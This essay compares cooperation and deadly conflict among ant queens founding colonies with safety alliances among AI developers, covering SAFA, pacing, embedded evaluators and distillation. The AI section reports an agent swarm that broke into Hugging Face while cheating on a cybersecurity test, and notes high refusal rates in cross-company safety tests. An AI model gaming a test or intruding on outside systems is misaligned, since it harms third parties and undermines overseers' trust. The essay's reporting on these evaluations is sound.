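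Adams and Balas (1999), in *Worker discrimination among queens in newly founded colonies of the fire ant*, used screens again and did find a slight preference for the mother. When all the workers were daughters of one queen, they bit her less often than they bit the other queen. A queen's condition and recent company mattered more. Adams and Balas temporarily kept some queens at a higher temperature, which made them invest in the brood and lose weight faster. Workers later attacked and killed these queens more often. Workers were also more likely to bite a queen who had been isolated than one who had stayed near the brood and workers.

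In Bernasconi and Keller's experiments, extra weight did not help a queen win, but in the heating experiment, queens who had lost weight faster died more often. Both results could be true if workers judge a queen by her condition while fights between queens depend on size. Heat may also have affected more than the queens' weight.

Because the screens prevented the queens from fighting, these experiments show how workers choose between queens, but not how often workers get to choose in an ordinary nest. Adams and Balas found that without screens, the presence of workers stimulated the queens to fight each other. According to Bernasconi and Strassmann, observers have seen fire ant workers attack queens who were already injured and queens whom experimenters had kept away from the brood. A queen who is losing a fight may be both injured and unable to reach the brood, so workers may often kill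 a queen whom her rival has already beaten.

Workers may play a larger part in eliminating queens in the black garden ant. Luke Holman told Live Science that workers bite a surplus queen and spray her with acid for several days until she dies. They usually stop when one queen is left, but occasionally they kill them all, which dooms the colony.

Holman and colleagues propose that workers identify the more productive queens by the smell of cuticular hydrocarbons, the waxy compounds that coat an ant's body. Several of these compounds were more abundant on queens whose reproductive organs were more mature and, to a lesser extent, on queens who produced more workers. Queens who survived also had more of them. A queen who saves her strength by rearing fewer workers may therefore be more likely to be targeted. She could avoid this by smelling more fertile than she is, but *Honesty is the best policy*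 (2010), the Royal Society's summary of the research, reports that the team found no sign of such cheating.

Holman and colleagues suggest that this threat of punishment reduces the benefit of selfishness and so supports cooperation. Their evidence that workers punish queens is correlational. Fertile queens may survive because workers spare them or because they are healthier and defeat their rivals. Teggers and colleagues did not see who started the fights in their pairs, and some of their queens died before any workers had emerged. In their earlier review, Bernasconi and Strassmann concluded that workers have little influence on the outcome. However strong the threat is, it does not remove the incentive to hold back, because the queens in Holman's own experiment still held back.

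A preference for fecund queens would also give workers some of the benefit of favouring their mothers without having to recognise them, because a queen with more offspring is more likely to be any given worker's mother. In the colonies studied by Bernasconi and colleagues, the surviving fire ant queen was the mother of about 57 per cent of the workers and larvae whose mothers were identified. A typical worker therefore had a slightly better than even chance that her mother would survive, even if the worker did nothing.

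### Why the fight is to the death

Animals that fight over food or mates often stop when one of them retreats. The loser goes without but can try again later. Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, used game theory to work out when this restraint should disappear. In their model, two contestants assess each other as they fight, until one gives up or dies. Whether restraint disappears depends largely on how the value of the prize compares with the value of the future, meaning what a contestant could still expect from life without the prize.

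A simplified version leaves out the assessment. Suppose that a queen wins a fight to the death with probability p, that the colony is worth V to its sole survivor, and that a queen who leaves can expect F. Fighting pays when

p × V > F, or equivalently p > F/V

No queen should risk her life if F is as large as V, but if F is zero, even a queen who is very likely to lose should fight, because leaving would bring her nothing. Bernasconi and Keller likewise conclude from the full model that when the future is worth little compared with the prize, an animal may fight even if its chance of winning is less than half.

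F shrinks for a queen during the founding phase. On the evening of the mating flight, she still has her full reserves and could look for another nest. By the time the workers emerge about three weeks later, she has lost half her weight and used two thirds of her energy, and she cannot count on raising a second brood alone. A fire ant queen could still try to take over a neighbour's nest, but this rarely succeeds unless her own daughters are there. Meanwhile, V has grown because the colony now has workers.

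In the invented example of four queens, whose colony succeeds 28 per cent of the time, a queen breaks even by fighting if her chance of winning is about 18 per cent, assuming she would have a 5 per cent chance of success on her own. If exhaustion had cut her chance of success alone to 0.5 per cent, she should fight if her chance of winning is above 2 per cent.

The formula assumes that only one queen can have the colony, but two queens could keep laying eggs side by side. If each produced half of the colony's future offspring, a queen with an even chance of winning a fight would gain nothing by starting one, because a certain half is worth as much on average as an even chance of the whole. A queen with a better than even chance would gain by attacking. Her partner would prefer to share but cannot stop her from attacking and has nowhere else to go, so both end up in a fight in which they risk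 everything.

Some queens leave the nest alive. Balas and Adams describe the fire ant associations as ending with the death or expulsion of all queens but one. Expulsion differs little from death in evolutionary terms, because an expelled queen who fails to enter another colony also leaves no fertile offspring.

### What has ended when the fighting starts

The queens' alliance usually ends while they still have enemies outside, so something other than the loss of those enemies probably ends it. The table describes each stage for the fire ant.

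| Stage | Danger from outside | What a living partner adds | What a sole survivor would own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging the nest | Predators, mature colonies | Help with digging, and reserves for later | An empty chamber |
| Sealed nest, about three weeks | Mature colonies that destroy new nests | Eggs and body reserves | Brood, but no workers |
| First weeks after the workers emerge | Brood raids, queens trying to take over the nest | Some defence against those queens, and more eggs | Workers, brood and all future offspring |

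When the workers emerge, the colony becomes exposed to raids and the brood no longer depends on the queens' body reserves. Bernasconi and Strassmann attribute the shift from cooperation to fighting to the second change, together with the enormous gain a queen can now make by having the colony to herself.

By this time the queens have also turned much of their reserves into workers, which are a partner's main contribution to winning the raids. If one queen kills another, the dead queen's daughters stay and defend the nest for the survivor, who loses only what her partner would have added later.

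The dates support this reading, though raids and fights overlap only partly. In the laboratory colonies of Bernasconi and colleagues, one queen died between 5 and 26 days after the first workers emerged, with a median of 11 days. In two of their field experiments, Adams and Tschinkel planted colonies soon after workers began to emerge, and raids had stopped within 10 or 11 days of planting. If queens in the field fight on the same schedule as those in the laboratory, around half of the deaths would occur during the raids and the rest later. But laboratory nests are warm and well fed, and raiding can continue for weeks on larger sites.

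The laboratory colonies never faced a raid, a predator or a mature colony, yet their queens lived together without killing each other for about three weeks and fought after the workers had emerged. A change in outside danger therefore can't have set off these fights. Unfamiliarity between queens does not seem to be the trigger either, since Bernasconi and Keller usually saw no aggression when they moved queens in with strangers before the workers emerged. Adams and Balas found that the presence of workers stimulates fights. Together, these findings suggest that queens respond to something inside the nest.

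This does not by itself prove that outside danger is irrelevant, because laboratory queens have instincts that evolved in the field and cannot know that no raiders will come. But the fights begin when raids do. If the danger of raids had kept queens together, natural selection should have favoured queens who waited until the raids were over before fighting.

Some biologists have attributed the fights to competition for food once the workers begin to forage. Food shortage alone is an unlikely cause, because the laboratory queens fought even though Bernasconi and colleagues gave their colonies minced beef every other day. But the first food from outside could still signal that the queens no longer need their partners, and these experiments did not separate the arrival of food from the arrival of workers.

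A partner is still useful, because fire ant queens help to keep out usurpers and can take over an enemy's nest. A queen who kills her partners during the raiding period loses some of this protection. She still benefits from the fight as long as a partner's help is worth less than the share of the colony's future that the partner would otherwise take.

Deaths before the workers emerge are harder to explain. In Pfennig's field experiment with the desert harvester ant, reported in 1995, 84 per cent of the colonies with several queens lost at least one before then, although drought or exhaustion could have killed many of them. Researchers have seen *Formica podzolica* queens fight to the death at this stage. Fire ant queens in groups of four are also more likely to die early than lone queens, and within those groups, queens that start out heavier are at greater risk. Starvation should kill the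 lightest queens first, so Bernasconi and Strassmann take this pattern as a sign of early aggression.

These early fights are compatible with the idea that queens turn on partners they no longer need, since a partner in a very large group may be a burden from the start. In the honeypot ant *Myrmecocystus mimicus*, early deaths were least common in groups of average natural size. They were more common in larger groups, as we would expect if surplus partners die first. But they were also more common in smaller groups, where the queens presumably needed each other most, so there must be another cause too.

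A queen's need for her partner's reserves cannot fully explain why she leaves her partner alive, because she can get some of those reserves by eating her. Tschinkel found that fire ant queens eat partners who have died in the sealed nest. Queens who had done so lost much less weight for each worker they produced than queens without food, and their workers were heavier. A living partner, however, can also lay eggs and tend the brood. Queens may also keep the peace because an early victory gains them little. A queen who kills her partner in the second week has risked her life for a nest without workers, and most such nests fail.

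Direct proof would require changing one of these conditions at a time, for example by exposing some colonies to raiders and sheltering others whose workers emerge on the same day. The exposed queens should fight later if the threat holds them together, but both groups should fight at about the same time if queens fight when their partners stop being useful. None of the experiments described here did this, so the case that queens fight when partners stop being useful rests on the timing of the fights and on the fact that they also happen in sheltered laboratory nests.

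This makes Premise 3 of the argument by analogy, that each partner at some point stops needing the others, more specific. The queens soon stop needing one another because each contributes once, and her contribution stays in the nest after she dies. An alliance whose partners must keep contributing, or can take their contributions when they leave, would lack that reason to break up, even if its members were as unrelated and evenly matched as the queens.

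## When do unrelated queens stay together for good?

Queens of the California harvester ant, *Pogonomyrmex californicus*, found their colonies alone in most of the species' range. But in some populations, two to fifty or more unrelated queens found a nest together, and several of them keep sharing the mature colony. Biologists call this primary polygyny and have studied it most closely in this species.

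Much of the research compares two sites in San Diego County, about 50 kilometres apart. *The foundress's dilemma* (Shaffer, Sasaki and colleagues, 2016) reports that 35 of 47 young nests at Pine Valley had more than one queen, compared with 1 of 17 at Lake Henshaw. Kinship does not explain the sharing, because *Ecological Drivers of Non-kin Cooperation in the Hymenoptera* (Ostwald, Haney and Fewell, 2022), a review of ants, bees and wasps, lists a relatedness of only 0.059 for nestmates in this species.

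The review lists more than a dozen other ants with good evidence that unrelated queens share a nest, but no species has primary polygyny as its only arrangement. Haney (2017) notes in *Ecological Drivers and Reproductive Consequences of Queen Cooperation* that desert harvester ant queens share mature colonies in one California population, while only one queen survives in adjacent populations. Local conditions therefore probably have a large influence on whether the queens fight.

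### A partner who remains useful

In *Cooperation among unrelated ant queens provides persistent growth and survival benefits*, Ostwald, Guo and colleagues (2021) collected newly mated queens at Pine Valley and randomly assigned them to live alone, in pairs or in fours in laboratory nests. They followed the colonies for ten months.

| Queens at the start | Colonies alive after ten months | Average time to reach ten workers |
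|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 30 | 184 days |
| Two | 20 of 30 | 102 days |
| Four | 26 of 30 | 70 days |

A colony counted as alive if it had at least one living queen, so groups had an advantage because they started with more queens. But each queen was also more likely to survive in a group than alone, and more likely in a group of four than in a pair.

Lone California harvester ant queens died fastest several weeks after their first workers had emerged, at a stage when fire ant queens are already killing their partners. One reason may be that harvester ant queens lack the reserves to raise a first brood without food, so they forage while founding the colony instead of sealing themselves in. Ostwald and colleagues found that the queens kept foraging after the first workers emerged and handed the task over gradually, so workers did not replace a partner all at once. Haney lists several other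 species in which queens both forage during founding and share mature colonies, including two tropical ants of the genus *Neoponera*.

The four-queen colonies survived almost nine times as often as the single-queen colonies. That is well above the n-times threshold of four, so joining would have benefited a queen on average even if only one of the four had lived to inherit the colony. The higher survival rate therefore explains why these queens join each other, but not why they don't fight later.

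The laboratory ants also had unlimited food less than ten centimetres away, no soil to dig and no predators, so the usual dangers cannot explain the deaths of the lone queens. Ostwald and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that queens in groups may save energy because each produces fewer workers, or may protect one another from disease by grooming. All the queens came from a population where founding alone is rare, and they may be worse at it than the queens of Lake Henshaw.

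### One aggressor in the nest

Shaffer and colleagues tested what happens when one queen in a group is likely to attack. They put six Pine Valley queens in each of 30 nests, and five Pine Valley queens and one from Lake Henshaw in each of another 19. For comparison, they kept 50 queens alone and 20 mixed pairs. The nests were narrow, soil-filled spaces between glass plates. They watched each nest for two minutes a day for 60 days and recorded attacks and deaths.

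Lake Henshaw queens were more aggressive, and a third of those with nestmates attacked them, compared with 11 per cent of Pine Valley queens. But a queen's origin was a poor predictor of aggression in her nest. The researchers saw it in 11 of the 19 mixed groups and in 16 of the 30 groups from Pine Valley alone. They therefore re-sorted the groups by behaviour, into 27 with at least one aggressor and 22 without.

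Attacking helped a queen outlive her nestmates. In 15 of the 27 groups with aggression, the most aggressive queen was the last survivor. We would expect this in only four or five groups if survival were unrelated to aggression. Nestmates clearly killed just 2 of the 35 aggressive queens. But groups with an aggressor died out sooner than groups without one, and their members had shorter lives on average.

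This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because Shaffer and colleagues sorted the queens into the two categories after seeing how they behaved. Queens in poor condition might both fight more and die sooner. Observers also have more days to see a longer-lived queen attack, which could exaggerate the link between aggression and survival. And most deaths had no visible connection with fighting. Of the 229 queens that died during the whole experiment, only 46 had the severed heads or abdomens that the researchers took as proof of a violent death.

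### When tolerance spreads

Shaffer and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out when tolerant queens would persist even if aggressors outlive their nestmates. Each simulated generation goes through five steps.

1. New queens land at random on a grid. In the first generation, 5 per cent are tolerant and the rest are aggressive.
2. Each queen moves to the spot within a set distance where most other queens are. Both types do this equally.
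3. Aggressive queens may start fights with their nestmates, and every fight kills one of the two. An aggressive queen wins 60 per cent of her fights with tolerant queens and half of her fights with other aggressive queens. Tolerant queens never start a fight.
4. Colonies with overlapping territories compete, beginning with the closest, and all the queens of the losing colony die. A colony's strength rises with its number of queens up to six and then falls. Its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the combined strength of the two colonies.
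5. Every surviving colony produces an equal share of the next generation, however many queens it has. Daughters are of the same type as their mothers, apart from occasional random switches.

The simulation ran for 200 generations, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. Tolerant queens took over only if queens gathered, or colonies competed, over a long enough distance. The more queens there were, the shorter this distance could be.

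An invented example shows why the number of competing neighbours matters so much. Suppose a colony with six queens is three times as strong as a colony with one, and all its neighbours have one queen. It has a 75 per cent chance of winning each contest, while a lone queen has a 50 per cent chance. Each of the six queens owns a sixth of whatever survives.

| Contests the colony must win | Expected share for a lone queen | Expected share for each of six queens |
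|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The queens split the colony six ways only once, but their greater strength helps them in every contest. A queen with few neighbours does better alone, but from the fifth contest onwards she does better sharing.

Some of the simulation's assumptions may favour tolerance. In the simulation, an aggressor that fought five tolerant nestmates in turn would win all five fights only 8 per cent of the time, whereas aggressors in the laboratory rarely died violently. The peak at six queens comes from work on other species.

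Another assumption is that daughters inherit their mother's type. Errbii, Ernst and colleagues looked for a genetic basis in *Evolutionary genomics of socially polymorphic populations of Pogonomyrmex californicus* (2024), sequencing 19 queens from Pine Valley and 16 from Lake Henshaw. They found a stretch of about eight million DNA letters that comes in two versions and that queens seem to inherit as a block. About 85 per cent of Pine Valley queens had two copies of one version, and 93 per cent of Lake Henshaw queens had at least one copy of the other. Four other regions of the genome differed between the sites.

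The exceptions mean that this block alone cannot determine whether a queen shares. It may not affect sharing, because the two populations were long isolated and could have diverged by chance or by adapting to some other local difference. To test whether it does, researchers need a population with both kinds of queen. Errbii and colleagues searched for several seasons without finding a suitable one, although Haney had earlier worked at a site where 14 of 21 colonies had several queens.

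The simulation also predicts that sharing should be more common where colonies are crowded. In 2013 Shaffer and colleagues mapped 11.9 colonies per hectare at Pine Valley and 9.1 at Lake Henshaw, and the Pine Valley colonies were more clustered. A year later Haney counted about 15 and 8. Both surveys fit the prediction, but they cover the same two places, and Shaffer and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because they studied only one population of each type. Sharing could also cause crowding, if colonies with several queens survive better. Haney also mentions a counterexample, a population of desert harvester ants in which queens found colonies together but colony density is lower.

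### The price of sharing

The laboratory colonies were too young to produce winged queens and males, the offspring through which a colony passes on its genes. Haney measured how many of these ants field colonies produced from 2012 to 2014 by hanging tent-shaped traps over nests during the mating season. Colonies that reproduced released an average of 639 winged ants at Pine Valley and 1,234 at Lake Henshaw. In 2014, 14 of 45 colonies reproduced at Pine Valley, compared with 33 of 36 at Lake Henshaw.

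After Haney controlled for site, colonies with several queens produced about as much as colonies with one. The shared colonies had about three queens on average, so each queen's share was roughly a third of a lone queen's. At the site with both kinds of colonies, he again found similar output per colony and lower output per queen in the shared ones.

Low output at Pine Valley seems to come from a shortage of food. Haney gave extra seeds to 14 shared colonies there between September 2015 and May 2016. The fed colonies that reproduced put an average of 16.5 grams into winged offspring, about the same as Lake Henshaw colonies in earlier years, while unfed colonies at Pine Valley put in 5.9 grams. Only six fed colonies and four unfed ones reproduced. Haney and Fewell (2018), in *Ecological drivers and reproductive consequences of non-kin cooperation by ant queens*, conclude that sharing is a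 response to difficult surroundings and not a way to reproduce more in good ones. A queen with a third of a poor colony still does better than most lone queens in such a place, who could expect nothing.

Shared colonies also had more workers active above ground. Haney suggests that these colonies may live longer, which would give each queen more mating seasons and could make up for her smaller annual output. Three years of trapping was too short to test this.

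Haney used genetic markers to identify the mothers of workers and winged ants, and found that most queens produced a fair share of both. A few produced less than their share of workers and more than their share of winged offspring, which suggests that cheating is possible. He proposes that neighbouring colonies outcompete those with cheats, which would keep cheats rare.

### Group selection or individual advantage?

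Biologists disagree about how to describe cooperation between unrelated queens. Shaffer and colleagues present it as group selection, because tolerant queens lose to aggressive ones within a nest, but peaceful nests outlast violent ones. *Non-kin Cooperation in Ants* instead explains joint founding by direct benefit, meaning that a queen joins because she will, on average, have more offspring of her own.

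Both descriptions can fit the same numbers. In the invented example below, every nest starts with six queens, and the last two columns give a queen's expected share of a surviving colony.

| Nest | Chance that the colony survives | Each tolerant queen | The aggressive queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tolerant queens | 60% | 10% | None present |
| Five tolerant, one aggressive | 12% | 1% | 7% |

In nests with both types, the aggressor does seven times as well as the tolerant queen. But if four out of five nests are peaceful, the average tolerant queen can expect 8.4 per cent, which is more than the aggressor's 7. Biologists can describe this as selection between groups outweighing selection within them, or as tolerant queens having more offspring on average. Shaffer and colleagues accept that the two methods are mathematically equivalent and that one could describe their results entirely in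 terms of individuals. They prefer the language of groups because it keeps the conflict between a queen's interest and her nest's in view.

Whether a queen would gain by attacking when all her partners are tolerant remains a factual question. In the table she would lose, because her prospects would fall from 10 per cent to 7. If attacking raised them to 15 per cent instead, every queen would be tempted to attack, although all six would do better if none did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Shaffer and colleagues see the nests as closer to it than to other standard games.

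Their simulation suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Its queens join groups regardless of type, so once nearly all queens are tolerant, a rare aggressor will almost always have tolerant partners. If she did better with them than tolerant queens do in peaceful nests, aggression would spread again. Where tolerance lasts in the simulation, then, it must also benefit the individual queen. The main laboratory results do not settle whether this is true of real queens, because they compare aggressors with their own nestmates and violent nests with peaceful ones, but not aggressors with queens in peaceful nests.

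### What lasting cooperation requires

The earlier account of fatal fighting assumed that a colony is worth the same to its owners whether it has one queen or several. If partners remain useful, a queen who kills them reduces the value of what she wins. Let Vₙ be the value of the colony with all n queens alive, V its value to a sole survivor, and w a queen's chance of winning the fight. If the queens share equally, she should keep the peace when

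Vₙ/n > w × V, or equivalently Vₙ/V > n × w

For equally strong queens, n × w is 1, so each benefits from peace if the colony is worth even slightly more with all of them alive. If one queen in a pair has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight, she benefits from peace only if the shared colony is worth more than 1.4 times as much as the colony she would own alone.

The first condition for lasting cooperation is therefore that queens continue to benefit from their partners. The partners need not be indispensable, since a queen who could survive without them may still do better with them. This makes Premise 3 of the argument by analogy too weak as it stands.

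Strong competition between colonies can increase that benefit, because a small advantage in strength helps in every contest. But competition isn't enough to keep queens together, since fire ant queens fight even though their young colonies raid one another.

Unrelated queens also stay together for good only if few of them are aggressive. The formula assumes that each queen decides whether to fight based on her prospects, but a queen who attacks regardless can ruin a nest in which every queen would have gained from peace.

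Finally, the queens must be able to share the colony's offspring. A mature colony produces hundreds of winged offspring a year, which several mothers can divide, though not necessarily equally. If the colony in the example of the pair were worth only 1.2 times as much with both queens alive, the stronger queen would fight over an equal split but should accept anything above 58 per cent. The weaker should accept anything above 25 per cent, so many splits would suit both. But a fire ant colony's offspring are just as divisible, so this condition cannot explain why fire ant queens fight and those of Pine Valley do not.

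No experiment described here measured Vₙ/V directly. The lone queens in the study by Ostwald and colleagues never had partners, so they didn't inherit jointly raised workers as a queen who kills her partners does. Researchers could measure the ratio by removing all but one queen from some shared colonies after the workers emerge and comparing those colonies with intact ones.

Queens can even share a colony without tolerating each other. In the Australian meat ant, *Iridomyrmex purpureus*, unrelated queens may start a nest together and become hostile as it grows. They then live in separate parts of the nest, and the same workers serve them all.

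## What do rival AI developers do together, and against which threats?

A founding queen puts her body reserves into the shared brood and cannot take them back. AI developers' contributions to their alliances are harder to specify. Some exchange information or test each other's models, some allow outside observers, and many have so far done little more than sign on.

Most of these alliances include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. They compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. All three also risk accidents with their own systems, copying of their models by outsiders, and government lawsuits or regulation.

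### Accidents and loss of control

The oldest alliance is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. Outsiders see little of this information, so they cannot easily judge its value.

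In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in its tests of whether models invent facts. Both companies learned about their own models from a competitor without having to reveal how they train them.

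A year later, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The accident alarmed the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged every developer to act as if the incident had been its own. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

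By then the three companies were already discussing a common standards body. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers.

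Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to the original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described SAFA as a plan on 28 September, and it does not appear to have launched by early December.

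The fullest account of the plan is a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer releases a model;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
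- certifying independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. It was considering former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and others for a leading post, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

The plan came about partly because the government had not acted. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

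If SAFA opens as planned, it will be the closest thing the developers have to a shared nest, with its own leaders, rules and staff. It currently has no confirmed members and no published way to punish a developer that ignores it.

### Slowing down, one company at a time

In his September essay, Amodei asked for more than common standards. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed slowing the development of the most capable models, which he called pacing. Training would continue, but developers would take the time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

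His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Third, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

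Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all expressed support. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

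The second step is the one that would require rivals to restrain themselves together, and by early December they had announced no common limit on the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation instead. He proposed five principles for a federal law:

- risk assessments, including before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally;
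- outside testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a limit on how fast AI can help to build its own successors;
- safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities.

Under the fourth principle, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

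Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 more were to follow. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

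According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic gave up a noticeable part of whatever lead it had, and its rivals promised nothing in return.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October. In it, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and listed this among the risks to the business. A false statement there could have had legal consequences.

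OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei's waiting period would instead restrict how quickly one model can help to make another. A developer could keep to either limit while ignoring the other, so the two statements did not amount to an agreement, even though they came on the same day.

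OpenAI had already urged the leading developers, in *AI progress and recommendations*, to agree on shared safety principles and to share safety research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in June 2026 Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. The developers have therefore found it easier to agree that somebody should be able to slow them down than to carry out a slowdown together.

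### Letting evaluators in

A developer that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the answer, since people who work inside a company can check whether it keeps its commitments. On 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the idea too.

The two companies have carried out the promise differently. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and in October it gave the most extensive access to METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI systems. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, drawing on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants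 s'installent chez Anthropic* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data and monitoring records |
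| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish anything based on conversations with employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so.

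The other three organisations working with OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

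Several AI safety researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The terms support the critics on the narrow question of access, because an evaluator who may speak freely only to approved colleagues does not have the access an employee has.

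Anthropic gives METR more generous terms than its other partners. It has created three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a different problem with the choice of Accenture. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that no one who does other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

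So far, each company lets outside evaluators examine only its own work. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what their six embedded colleagues see. From these evaluations, rivals can learn only what the evaluators publish. The developers have no agreement yet, but if they make one, published evaluations could one day give each developer confidence that its rivals are keeping it.

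### Copying by outside rivals

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's computers, by asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is known as distillation. If developers forbid it in their terms of use, the copier can spread the questions over many accounts, and a developer that sees only its own traffic may miss part of the pattern.

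Sharing such warnings is therefore useful to competitors. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation attempts, especially by Chinese companies. This requires less trust than a joint slowdown, because a developer can warn its rivals about a suspicious customer without slowing its own work.

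Amodei's September essay connected the two subjects. He wanted China to remain behind during any American slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supported action against unauthorised distillation, stronger protection against model theft, and limits on exports of advanced chips. A developer that slows down loses less if outsiders cannot catch up by copying it, but it still loses ground to the other members of the alliance, who can advance without copying it.

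Copying mostly threatens the developers' own lead, though a copy that lacks the original's safeguards could also harm the public. An accident such as a runaway swarm of agents could harm people who have never bought an AI product. Developers who cooperate against copying can therefore see themselves as protecting the public when everyone else thinks they are defending their market share.

### Political pressure

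Developers also face government pressure to act. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the industry in 2026, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others. Between September and December, developers signed or appeared in support of three sets of public commitments.

| Commitments | Companies | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a review by a board committee | Voluntary |
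| Paris call for AI safety and security, November | Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting down systems that go wrong | Means of enforcement unclear |
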